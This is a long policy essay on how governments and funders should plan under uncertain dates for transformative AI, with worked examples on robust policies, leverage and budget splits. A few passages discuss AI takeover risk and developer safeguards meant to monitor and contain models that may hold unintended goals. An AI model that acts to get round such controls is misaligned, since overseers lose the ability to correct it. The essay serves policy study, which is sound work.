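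A robust policy can let some people who disagree about dates agree on what to do. If testing capacity had a value of 9 in every window instead of 7, Early would prefer it to emergency powers (9 against 8.4) and Middle would prefer it to the agency (9 against 8.0). Late would still choose the agency, at 11.7, so someone confident enough of late arrival has good reason to turn down even an excellent robust policy.

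The best evidence that robust policies exist outside invented examples is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team. Three of that team then had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two camps nevertheless agreed on a substantial list of policies:

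- Governments should build the expertise to follow the AI industry, and should watch for companies making rapid advances in secret.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have legal protection.
- Nobody should let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
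- Research on alignment deserves investment.

So people whose timelines differ by decades can support the same measures. But they agreed only that each measure is worth having, not on which should come first. *AI 2027* treats alignment as extremely important because it predicts that other ways of controlling AI will fail as AI becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those other ways to keep working. The two camps would probably divide a fixed research budget quite differently.

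Judging a policy by its general aim rather than its lead time can also put it in the wrong category. International coordination is on Sarma and colleagues' list of robust policies, yet the new international agency is the most date-dependent option in the example. A forum that meets next month can help even if AI arrives early, but an agency that depends on a treaty can't. Sarma and colleagues concede that if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time.

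For the same reason, their remark that the difference between 2027 and 2030 is "of limited operational consequence" is too general. It is true of a decision to hire more technical experts, which is sensible either way, but not of the inspectorate in the previous section, where moving the dates three years earlier made the plan impossible to finish in time.

### Does it cost more to prepare too late than too early?

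If being unprepared is much worse than preparing unnecessarily, a government should prepare for early arrival even if it thinks that unlikely. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this.

One argument for preparing in the 2020s is that if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s, unprepared governments could have no safeguards against dangerous capabilities, chaotic regulation and a weaker position against better-organised rivals. If it arrived in 2050 instead, a country that had prepared would have spent money early on testing facilities and skilled staff, which it could use anyway.

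One objection to preparing for a speculative danger is that it takes money and people away from present ones. Badly designed rules also favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and may block defensive uses of AI. They discourage research too, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to an extreme, the argument for preparing can justify almost any spending, since one can always point to a possible catastrophe.

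The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides have different policies in mind. The case for preparing early relies on testing facilities and expertise, which are cheap and useful in any event. The case against relies mostly on restrictions. A simple rule shows how much this matters:

prepare if *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the probability of early arrival, *H* is the harm that preparation would prevent if AI did come early, and *C* is the cost of preparing unnecessarily. If the harm is 100 times the cost, as it might be for a small testing team, preparing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%. Early, Middle and Late, who put the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 at 50%, 20% and 5%, would all prepare. If the harm is 10 times the cost, the threshold is about 9%, and only Early and Middle would prepare. For an expensive restriction, where the harm is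 only twice the cost, the threshold is about 33%, and only Early would go ahead. A large enough imbalance between harm and cost can therefore make the date irrelevant, but the planner has to show how large it is for each policy.

Winter and Bullock (2026) take the argument furthest in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the risks are obvious will probably be too late. They think a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth the money if it has a 5% chance of helping with "the most important invention in human history".

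Winter and Bullock apply this only to public money and effort. They are much more careful about rules that burden developers, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and find it hard to change course. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

That distinction answers much of the case against early preparation. But a 5% chance of helping is a low threshold that emergency powers, the agency and testing capacity would all meet, so the argument supports a larger budget but doesn't show how to divide it. Frontier AI experts are also scarce, so even a government with unlimited money would have to choose where to send them first.

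### Small differences and large ones

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that people in AI safety were putting too much effort into timelines. He held that most of the necessary actions are the same for any reasonable range of dates: better risk assessment, coordination between developers, serious regulation, basic safety research, and capable people in companies and governments. He thought existing systems were already alarming enough to justify all of these.

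Brundage also doubted that knowing a date helps much. Between 2020 and 2022, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI were confident, correctly, that AI would get much better at producing language and images, but this did little to help them prepare. They still had to examine each system as it appeared, deal with risks they could not have foreseen, and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

This is good evidence that a correct forecast can have little value, but it comes from a team already working inside the company building the systems. A legislature that needs three years to set up an inspectorate can't just react to each new model, so it has more to gain from early warning. Brundage also accepted that timelines of one year and 100 years would call for different actions. The essay's claim is about small and moderate differences, and Brundage offered to reconsider if someone gave realistic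 examples in which timelines within a reasonable range led to substantially different policies.

When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he still thought many policies were fairly independent of the exact timeline. But in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he had come to believe most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is. The essay also predicts that dozens of companies will have systems capable of catastrophe within a few years at most. Since that leaves little time to create new institutions, Brundage was particularly interested in what governments could do with their existing legal powers. The date therefore affected which means of regulating dangerous AI he focused on, although the aim didn't depend on it.

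Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further than Brundage did in 2022. They argue that a policy is too fragile to be worth pursuing if every new forecast changes its merits. They think the danger has been clear for years and that a pause makes sense whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty.

They also describe a mistake people make with median dates. Someone abandons a project that would reach its full effect in 2029, spends months looking for a quicker one, and ends up with something worse. That person forgot that the first project would have done some good before 2029 and that AI may well arrive after the median date. The warning about point estimates is sound, and the planner in the example avoids the mistake by scoring every policy across all three windows.

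The broader claim is weaker, even for a pause. Christiano and Erdil, whose predicted dates are far apart, disagree about whether to start one now. Some people fear that a premature campaign would use up political support needed at the critical moment. Campaigners reply that political influence grows with use, and that the public needs time to get used to the idea. If they are right, it is best to start campaigning now on any timeline, but if support does run out, the best time to use it depends on the date.

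Critics of the campaigners point to other choices that depend on the date. The current US administration will make any crucial decisions that fall before January 2029, so advocates would need Republican allies to influence them, whereas Democrats have a roughly even chance of holding the presidency after that. A doctorate in machine learning is a good investment if its holder can use it for ten years, but a poor one if the key decisions come in three. Today's safety techniques are more valuable if the most dangerous systems resemble current ones, which is more likely if those systems arrive soon.

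Both groups accept that fine distinctions between timelines are usually useless. A government that expects mass unemployment needs much the same policies whether it has five years or seven. The difference between 2, 5 and 20 years is more likely to matter. But even a short gap can be decisive if it crosses a deadline, such as January 2029.

### Strategies that change around 2030

A few months after Brundage's 2022 essay, other people working on AI governance offered the kind of example he had asked for. They compared AGI arriving in 5 to 10 years with AGI arriving in 15 to 20, using 2030 as the dividing line.

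| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely builders | One of fewer than 15 companies already trying | Possibly one of more than 50 companies, or a government |
| China | Much less likely to lead | More likely to lead |
| Supply of advanced chips | A few firms control it | More firms at every stage |
| National policy | Too slow to have strong good effects | Has time to work |
| Priorities | Safety culture inside the leading companies; recruiting senior researchers | Building a wider research community, including in China; working with governments |

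They also thought that short timelines justify more risk. A funder who wants a particular organisation to exist, but has found founders who are good rather than ideal, can wait two years for better ones if AGI is 15 years away. If AGI is five years away, the funder should probably accept the founders available.

This passes the test at the start of the section, since a funder with one grant to give would choose differently on each side of the line. It shows that a gap of about ten years can change strategy, but not that a gap of two years can. One critic noted that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points. The same critic worried about risky projects that look attractive only to people who are overconfident that AI will arrive early. The expected benefit of these projects if AI comes soon may be smaller than the damage they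 do if it doesn't.

The table also relies on predictions about politics, and one of those, that governments would stay out of the way until 2030, has held up only partly. The United States restricted chip exports, and Winter and Bullock report that by April 2026 California and New York had passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan could still find no concrete federal action in 2026 on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, measures that both sides of the timelines debate support. A planner who expected AGI before 2030 and ignored governments altogether would have missed opportunities, but the doubts about how fast national policy can work were reasonable.

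### When robust policies are too weak

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to avoid the question of dates. Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?*, written in March 2025, lists policies that Clark had supported because they help on any timeline:

- independent testing of AI models
- better monitoring of AI's economic effects
- investment in chip factories and electricity
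- stronger security at AI companies.

Clark called these "no regret" actions but said they would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027.

Stronger measures were available, but Clark expected to regret them if AI came later. Extreme security at AI companies would make life miserable for their staff, slow research and perhaps provoke companies into abandoning the security measures. Mandatory testing by outsiders before release would add friction and could provoke the kind of opposition that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, had met the year before. Dramatic public demonstrations of how people might misuse AI could get politicians' attention, but they might also inspire someone to misuse it, and the public would be less likely to believe the next warning if the dangers failed to appear.

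Clark calls an action "no regret" if it is useful whatever happens. A government can still regret such an action in the technical sense if another would have been much better. In the example, testing capacity does good in every window, but if AI arrives by the end of 2029, the government ends up 3 points worse off than it would have been with emergency powers. With real policies, that gap could be the difference between a contained accident and a disaster. Clark's argument is therefore direct evidence that dates matter. Even a government that does everything on the robust list still has to decide how likely early arrival is before it takes steps with serious downsides.

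Policies can move between the two lists, however. Clark put mandatory outside testing among the measures to regret if AI came late. Eight months later, the joint essay in Asterisk called for independent auditors to evaluate frontier systems regularly, and two of its authors expect AI to change the world slowly. Whether an audit is a robust policy depends a good deal on its design. A two-week check by an experienced team costs a developer far less than an open-ended licence application.

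Costly measures also have to fit the danger when it comes. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that knowing superintelligence will matter doesn't help us decide what to do, because we know little about the systems, their risks or the governments that will face them. Specific proposals for superintelligence have mostly turned out not to apply, and Leicht prefers more robust measures. If ministers in the example drafted their emergency powers for the wrong kind of danger, and the payoff by the end of 2029 was 6 instead of 10, Early's score for those powers would fall to 6.4, below the 7 for testing capacity. Even someone who is quite sure that AI is coming soon may therefore do best with a general-purpose policy.

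### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the harm they cause. They divide resilience policies into four groups. Three should help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government
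- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and help for defenders who want to use AI.

The fourth group includes promoting competition, releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously anyway and being ready to change course.

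They argue that a compromise won't resolve this conflict. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies might contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and lets one flaw in a widely used model affect everybody. Spreading AI widely has the opposite advantages and dangers. This disagreement is mainly about what AI will be able to do, and only partly about when. Someone who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence in 2050 would also hesitate to release every model openly. But the date is evidence about which view is right, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree in the joint essay that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if AI matching the best humans at virtually everything is in use within a decade.

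In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan gave a more practical reason to put resilience first. Publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions on leading companies could delay the spread of a dangerous capability only by months. They argued that governments would do better to protect the likely targets. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars of damage, the main response was better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, with no restrictions on who could use the internet. Against biological attacks, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

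These measures are useful on any timeline, but many are slow. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and private organisations, and that the US government is bad at all of this. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. If a dangerous capability arrives next year, a programme that takes five years to reach most hospitals will protect few of them in time.

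Restrictions that gain a few months are much more useful to a government that has already started on those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders useful time to prepare. Unlike the invented government, which had to choose one policy, a real one can often combine a quick measure with a slow one. The shorter it thinks the timeline is, the more reason it has to start the slow measure before the quick one is finished.

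## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A planner who can fund several projects should divide effort between early and late arrival by multiplying the probability of each scenario by its leverage, the good that the effort would do if that scenario came true. The same effort may do far more good in one window than in another. The pooled forecast from the three invented advisers gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, 30% from 2030 to 2036 and 45% after 2036. The simplest split would follow these probabilities and give early arrival a quarter of the money, without accounting for leverage.

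Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave an early mathematical version of this argument. It compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work on a hard problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth less if many other people will also work on the problem. The value of early-arrival work, relative to late-arrival work, is a product of three ratios:

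relative value = probability ratio × relevance ratio × crowding ratio

The probability ratio is how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival. The relevance ratio compares how well people can target each kind of work today, and the crowding ratio is how much more work the late problem will receive in total. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival does about three times as much good as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

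A second version of the model assumes that work today attracts more work later. In that version, late-arrival work is about one and a half times as valuable as early-arrival work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two versions. Estimates of the crowding ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30, so early-arrival work could be more valuable under one researcher's estimates and late-arrival work under another's.

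### What success is worth in each scenario

Preventing a disaster is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Forethought's note on leverage, which Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote in January 2026, adds this to the calculation. They consider three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and they distinguish two ways of doing good:

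takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in a future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

Research on keeping AI under control mainly has takeover impact, while work to stop a small group from using AI to seize a country mainly has trajectory impact.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities. They estimated each probability assuming that the conditions in the rows above it hold.

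| If AI research is fully automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything (Taylor) | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe (Taylor) | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values hold power (Taylor) | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They think their values through and cooperate (Taylor) | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Value of the future, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
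| Value of the future, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's percentages for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. MacAskill's figures are much lower because they include only a 14–20% chance that people with good enough values will hold power. Only the ratios within each row matter for choosing between scenarios, and both authors rank 2035 highest. They expect AI to improve faster after automation in the 2027 scenario, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power. They think China would be about as likely as the United States to lead by 2045, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership.

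Taylor's 2035 value is 29% higher than the 2027 value (0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29), so someone choosing between the two scenarios should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there. On MacAskill's estimates, the threshold is 54%. Neither threshold accounts for how likely each scenario is.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, because skilled people would be scarce if AI came early. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. By 2035 they would have had time to build organisations, and they might be able to hire large numbers of human-controlled AI researchers. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people who work on the quality of the future to focus on 2045, since the chance of avoiding takeover is higher if AI comes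 later.

The values are guesses about the next century, and the authors warn that making them "on a different day" could easily have put 2027 first. Before the calculation, they expected the longest timelines to lead to the best futures, but they changed their minds after considering China's influence. The advice, which differs for researchers and funders, is more reliable because it depends mostly on how fast people and money can be put to use. However, it needs updating because the end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note came out and is now about one year away. A researcher who needs a year of training would no longer be ready in time.

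### Combining leverage with the pooled forecast

To combine these values with the pooled forecast, the planner also needs to know how much a given amount of effort would reduce the risk in each window. Suppose the reduction is 1.5 percentage points for early arrival, 1.0 for the middle window and 0.5 for late arrival.

| | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 30% | 45% |
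| Assumed risk reduction (points) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Value of the future (Taylor) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Product | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| Share of the total | 41% | 42% | 16% |

Early and middle arrival have nearly equal shares of the total, while late arrival has 45% of the probability but 16% of the total. With MacAskill's values, the shares are 35% for early arrival, 44% for middle and 21% for late.

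The windows match the years only loosely. The 2027 estimate stands in for all dates up to the end of 2029, and the 2045 estimate stands in for all later dates and for the possibility that transformative AI never arrives. The events also differ, since companies may fully automate AI research some time before AI transforms the world.

An essay on the blog Multiplier uses much steeper leverage. Compared with a crucial period between 2029 and 2036, it counts effort as three times as valuable if the period falls before 2029 and a third as valuable if it falls after 2036. Applied to the pooled forecast, these multipliers give early arrival about 62% of the total. By comparison, counting Early's forecast twice raises the early share in the table only from 41% to 48%. The planner's assumptions about leverage therefore matter more here than a moderate change in the weight given to each forecast, but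 the evidence for them is weaker. The essay's multipliers are roughly adapted from answers to a different question in a 2024 internal survey, and the essay says they may be "totally wrong".

Hedging against early arrival means giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify, because it would do unusual harm. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge more, since the world would be least prepared for early arrival. He suspects that specialists in AI risk already hedge heavily and may even be betting on early arrival. The Multiplier essay expresses less concern, and suggests that the field's present division of effort may be close to the right one based on the essay's own numbers. Neither source has data on how much of the field's effort goes to each scenario, so this disagreement is hard to settle.

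*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, which introduces an interview with Ord, calls it a common mistake to choose the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact. A planner who avoids this mistake would fund work on early arrival as a hedge only while no other project was expected to do more good.

### Reasons for leverage to differ

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, collects the main reasons why effort might do more good in one scenario than another. One is neglect. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person's contribution matters more. But people who expect to have more time can build up their resources. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two-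 to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. Neglect is still a reason to focus on early arrival if everyone else's efforts grow faster than this.

We can also better predict the circumstances of an early arrival. If AI arrives in two years, we can guess which companies will build it, what methods they will use and who will be in government. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord calls the difficulty of seeing further ahead "nearsightedness" and suggests that specific research on a distant risk could have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. But money, trained people and political influence stay useful in many possible futures. Unpredictability is therefore a better reason to make projects for late arrival flexible than to have none.

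A third consideration is option value, the benefit of being able to change plans later. Someone who prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong still has time to prepare for late arrival, while someone who makes the opposite mistake does not. People who work on urgent problems also gain skills they can use on slower ones. But Delaney points out that some long-term work, such as building a community, takes many years and can't be rushed.

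People who agree about when AI will arrive may still divide their effort differently because they disagree about how dangerous it is. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the risk may come from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, which is a reason to prepare for early arrival. But if disaster is almost certain when AI comes soon, late arrival may offer the only realistic chance of changing the outcome.

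Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, which is another reason to favour late arrival. The Multiplier essay tests this with an example. A graduate can take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which makes each later year of work 40% more valuable until the end of 2036. If the graduate plans only for a median arrival date at the end of 2033, the choices are equal, because seven years of work without the degree are worth as much as five years with it at 1.4 each.

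The essay then replaces the single date with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will happen. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% later. Starting work now covers the first two periods, for a score of 15 + 45 = 60. Taking the degree misses the first period but makes work in the second 1.4 times as valuable, for a slightly higher score of 45 × 1.4 = 63. With the essay's leverage multipliers, the score is about 87 for starting now and 60 for the degree.

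The degree is the worse choice if work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as valuable as work from 2029 to 2036, and the essay estimates that it is three times as valuable. But the example assumes that a new graduate is as effective in the first year of work as in the tenth. If beginners achieve little before 2029, they give up less by studying.

Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early arrival are somewhat stronger, and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecast puts the chance of AI having arrived at 30%. In the pooled forecast, that date is early 2031 and the median is late 2035, assuming the probability for 2030 to 2036 is spread evenly. Planning around the earlier date is a useful correction for someone who plans only around the median, though Delaney agrees that the ideal method is to weigh a project's effects across all possible dates.

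### Work that cannot wait

A common argument for doing urgent work first is that if AI arrives soon, only work done now will help, and if it arrives late, there will be time for everything else. This is right about work that is both quick and useful only if AI arrives late. A government has little reason to write detailed rules this year for a kind of AI that may not exist until 2040, because officials could write better ones in 2038.

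The argument fails for projects that take a long time however much money they receive. Suppose an international inspection agency needs seven years to negotiate its treaty, get it ratified and train inspectors. If governments start in January 2027, the agency will be ready at the end of 2033, and the pooled forecast gives a 58% chance that transformative AI arrives after that. If they wait until January 2030, the agency will be ready at the end of 2036, and that chance falls to 45%. Waiting three years therefore cuts the agency's chance of being ready in time by more than a fifth.

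Waiting has one advantage: if AI arrives before 2030, which has a 25% chance of happening, the governments never have to spend the money. Even so, they should start now if an agency that is ready in time would be worth at least twice its cost, because the extra 13-point chance of success from starting now is then worth more than the 25% chance of saving the money. The threshold is lower if governments can stop spending when AI arrives early.

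Delay does even more harm when a project's growth builds on itself. If a research community grows by 25% a year, starting three years late leaves it about half the size at every later date. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the personal example of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income. It began with two founders in 2009 and had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. A founder who had put it off to do something more urgent could not have made up the lost growth at the end.

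A funder also cannot switch such work on and off as forecasts change. Sarma and colleagues note that research programmes take years to mature, a skilled workforce needs steady support, and large computing projects take a long time to buy and build. They recommend that governments fund all three continuously, regardless of current forecasts.

We should be careful about calling work slow, though. Ord's 2014 essay compares some research to a skyscraper, where builders must finish each storey before they start the next. But Ord was unsure how many years ahead such research has to begin, and the essay's business examples suggest a couple of years at most. AI may also shorten projects that are mostly research, though it is less likely to shorten those that depend on trust between governments or on people gaining experience. A planner should ask which step limits the speed of a slow project, since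 a project that is slow only because it lacks staff might be able to wait.

### How much value a long project loses

Even a project that has to start now may not be worth starting if AI will probably arrive before it is finished. Ord has a simple way to estimate the loss. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, write it, publish it and let readers absorb it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline:

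expected value = value if ready in time × probability of being ready in time

If the chance of arrival within five years is 50% instead, the book keeps half its value. To be a better choice than a quick project that is certain to finish in time, the book would have to do more than 1.25 times as much good if the chance of arrival is 20% (1 ÷ 0.8), and more than twice as much if it is 50%.

Ord thinks many long projects meet this standard, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. That guess is plausible for a person with an unusual talent or opportunity. For a funder choosing among many similar proposals, the best slow project may be only slightly better than the best quick one, so a 20% loss could change the decision.

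The calculation is also a little generous to long projects. Ord notes separately that work on AI safety and governance is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes quick work more valuable. If it makes quick work 1.5 times as valuable, the book has to do nearly 1.9 times as much good at a 20% chance of arrival, and three times as much at 50%. A book also counts as on time if it appears a month before transformative AI arrives, although hardly anyone would have read it by then. But some long projects do good before they are finished, as when a doctoral student publishes a useful safety technique in the second year.

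In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord rejected the advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He also mentioned building a European or international alternative to American AI, a project whose value depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. Starting one would be pointless if AI were two years away, but if it were ten years away, this "could be the most important thing". The 80% rule would treat such a project the same as a book. The project's value also depends on whether it could catch up with the leading American companies, which probably takes longer than building its first model.

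### Safeguards that are ready at any time

AI companies face the same choice between quick and slow work in their safety research. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind handles it. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach to safety, with safeguards that developers could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary.

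This means choosing safeguards that fit the way companies already build AI. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use for signs of danger, and restrict dangerous abilities to approved users. They can also limit what the model can access, in case it has goals they did not intend. Other approaches might offer stronger guarantees in theory, but they may not be ready in time. Shah and colleagues leave this more fundamental research out of their plan, though they accept that it could make AI safer in the long run.

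This priority makes sense for a company that may need safeguards within a few years, but a safeguard that is ready quickly may still be too weak. Shah and colleagues assume that AI's abilities won't make large, sudden jumps as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, they can test their safeguards on each new system and correct mistakes before the next. Their assumption allows for rapid progress in calendar time, and they expect AI to do more of the safety work if progress speeds up. If a very different kind of AI replaced today's systems before 2035, safeguards designed for current methods might also need replacing.

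*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the related phrase "anytime preparedness" for running several projects at once, some quick and some slow. The quick project adapts an existing model into a guardrail that estimates how likely a request is to cause harm. The slow one aims to build a new kind of system, called Scientist AI, with much stronger safety guarantees. Whenever dangerous AI arrived, the researchers would have the best protection they had developed by then.

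This version is more useful to a planner funding a whole field because it includes the fundamental research that DeepMind's plan leaves out. A single company can reasonably concentrate on safeguards for the next few years if someone else is funding the slower work. But if every company does this and nobody else funds that work, the better safeguards won't exist in 2040 either.

### Dividing a budget of 100

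A reader of Delaney's essay suggested making a table of possible projects and arrival windows, with an estimate of leverage in each cell. The planner can use such a table to divide a budget of 100 between three kinds of project:

- Quick projects are useful within a year, such as lending government experts to AI companies or adding safeguards to current models.
- Robust projects include expanding a laboratory that tests AI.
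- Slow projects take many years, such as founding a research field or negotiating an inspection treaty.

The planner scores each kind of project from 0 to 10 for how much of the possible good it would do in each window. These scores are invented. The planner then weights the scores by the shares from the earlier table (41%, 42% and 16%), which already combine probability with leverage. For quick projects, the weighted score is (0.41 × 8) + (0.42 × 4) + (0.16 × 2), or about 5.3.

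| | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 | Weighted score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick projects | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 39 |
| Robust projects | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 37 |
| Slow projects | 0 | 4 | 10 | 3.3 | 24 |

The last column divides the budget in proportion to the weighted scores. This is the best division if each kind of project has diminishing returns of the form Cotton-Barratt assumed, where every doubling of its budget adds the same benefit. For example, the hundredth expert a government lends to AI companies does much less good than the first. Slow projects get almost a quarter of the money even though they do nothing if AI arrives by the end of 2029.

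The planner can now check how much each input matters.

| Change | Quick | Robust | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original division | 39 | 37 | 24 |
| Count Early's forecast twice | 42 | 37 | 21 |
| Use Early's forecast alone | 48 | 38 | 14 |
| Use Late's forecast alone | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Use Multiplier's leverage | 46 | 37 | 17 |
| Ignore leverage and use only the pooled probabilities | 28 | 34 | 39 |

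(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Robust projects get between 34 and 38 in every case, so Early and Late could agree on about a third of the budget. Even using only their own forecasts, each would fund all three kinds of project.

The division depends most on the assumption of diminishing returns. If every unit of money did as much good as the one before, the planner should spend all 100 on quick projects, because they have the highest score. That decision would also be fragile, because with MacAskill's values for the future in place of Taylor's, quick and robust projects both score almost exactly 5.0, and a tiny change in either score would move the whole budget from one to the other.

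Constant returns are unrealistic for a government that funds most of a field, but they are a fair approximation for a small foundation, whose grants are too small to use up the good opportunities of any kind. The foundation should look at what others already fund and give everything to the kind of project where an extra grant would do the most good. If the field spends only 10 of its 100 on slow projects, the foundation should probably fund those, even if its staff expect AI to arrive early.

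People can specialise for the same reason. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in important government jobs should concentrate on very early arrival, and school students on later dates, even if they all believe the same forecast. Ord recommended something similar in the interview with Wiblin, and warned against treating one date as certain and letting everyone else make the same bet.

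## Writing rules that take effect on events instead of dates

A government can pass a rule today that takes effect only when someone observes a particular event, called the trigger. Legislators don't have to agree on when the trigger will occur. Those who expect transformative AI in 2029 can vote for the rule because the country will soon need it, and those who expect transformative AI in 2050 can vote for the rule because it will impose very little burden until then.

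An expensive restriction that prevents harm worth only twice its cost makes sense if the chance of early arrival is above 33%, so of the three invented forecasters only Early would support it. Suppose instead that the restriction stays dormant until a trigger, and that the chance of a false alarm is 10% if AI comes late. Ignoring the small cost of drafting, the expected cost of preparing unnecessarily falls to a tenth, and the threshold falls to just under 5%. Middle, at 20%, would now support the restriction, and Late, at 5%, barely would too. But if the trigger also failed in one out of five cases of early arrival, the threshold would rise to about 6% and Late would no longer support the restriction, so agreement depends on finding a reliable trigger.

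### The parts of an event-based rule

Suppose a government wants the power to pause AI training if AI begins to speed up its own development too much. The rule needs five parts.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much faster a company's research goes with AI than without it |
| Threshold | Twice as fast |
| Who measures | A public testing laboratory with access to the company's records |
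| What follows | Within a month, the company pauses training of larger models until it passes a security inspection |
| How the rule lapses | The pause ends when the company passes, and the power expires after five years unless the legislature renews it |

Indicators cost money to maintain even when nothing triggers them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that they need steady data collection and specialised analysts, without which monitoring becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning. A threshold set too low causes false alarms, which make people stop trusting the system and press for looser standards, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed.

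A company bound by such a rule shouldn't decide whether its own speed-up counts as reaching the threshold, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Under the rule in the table, Anthropic could have continued at 1.97 but would have had to pause at 2.00.

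The consequence has to be specific enough for others to plan around. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if the trigger occurred and they did nothing.

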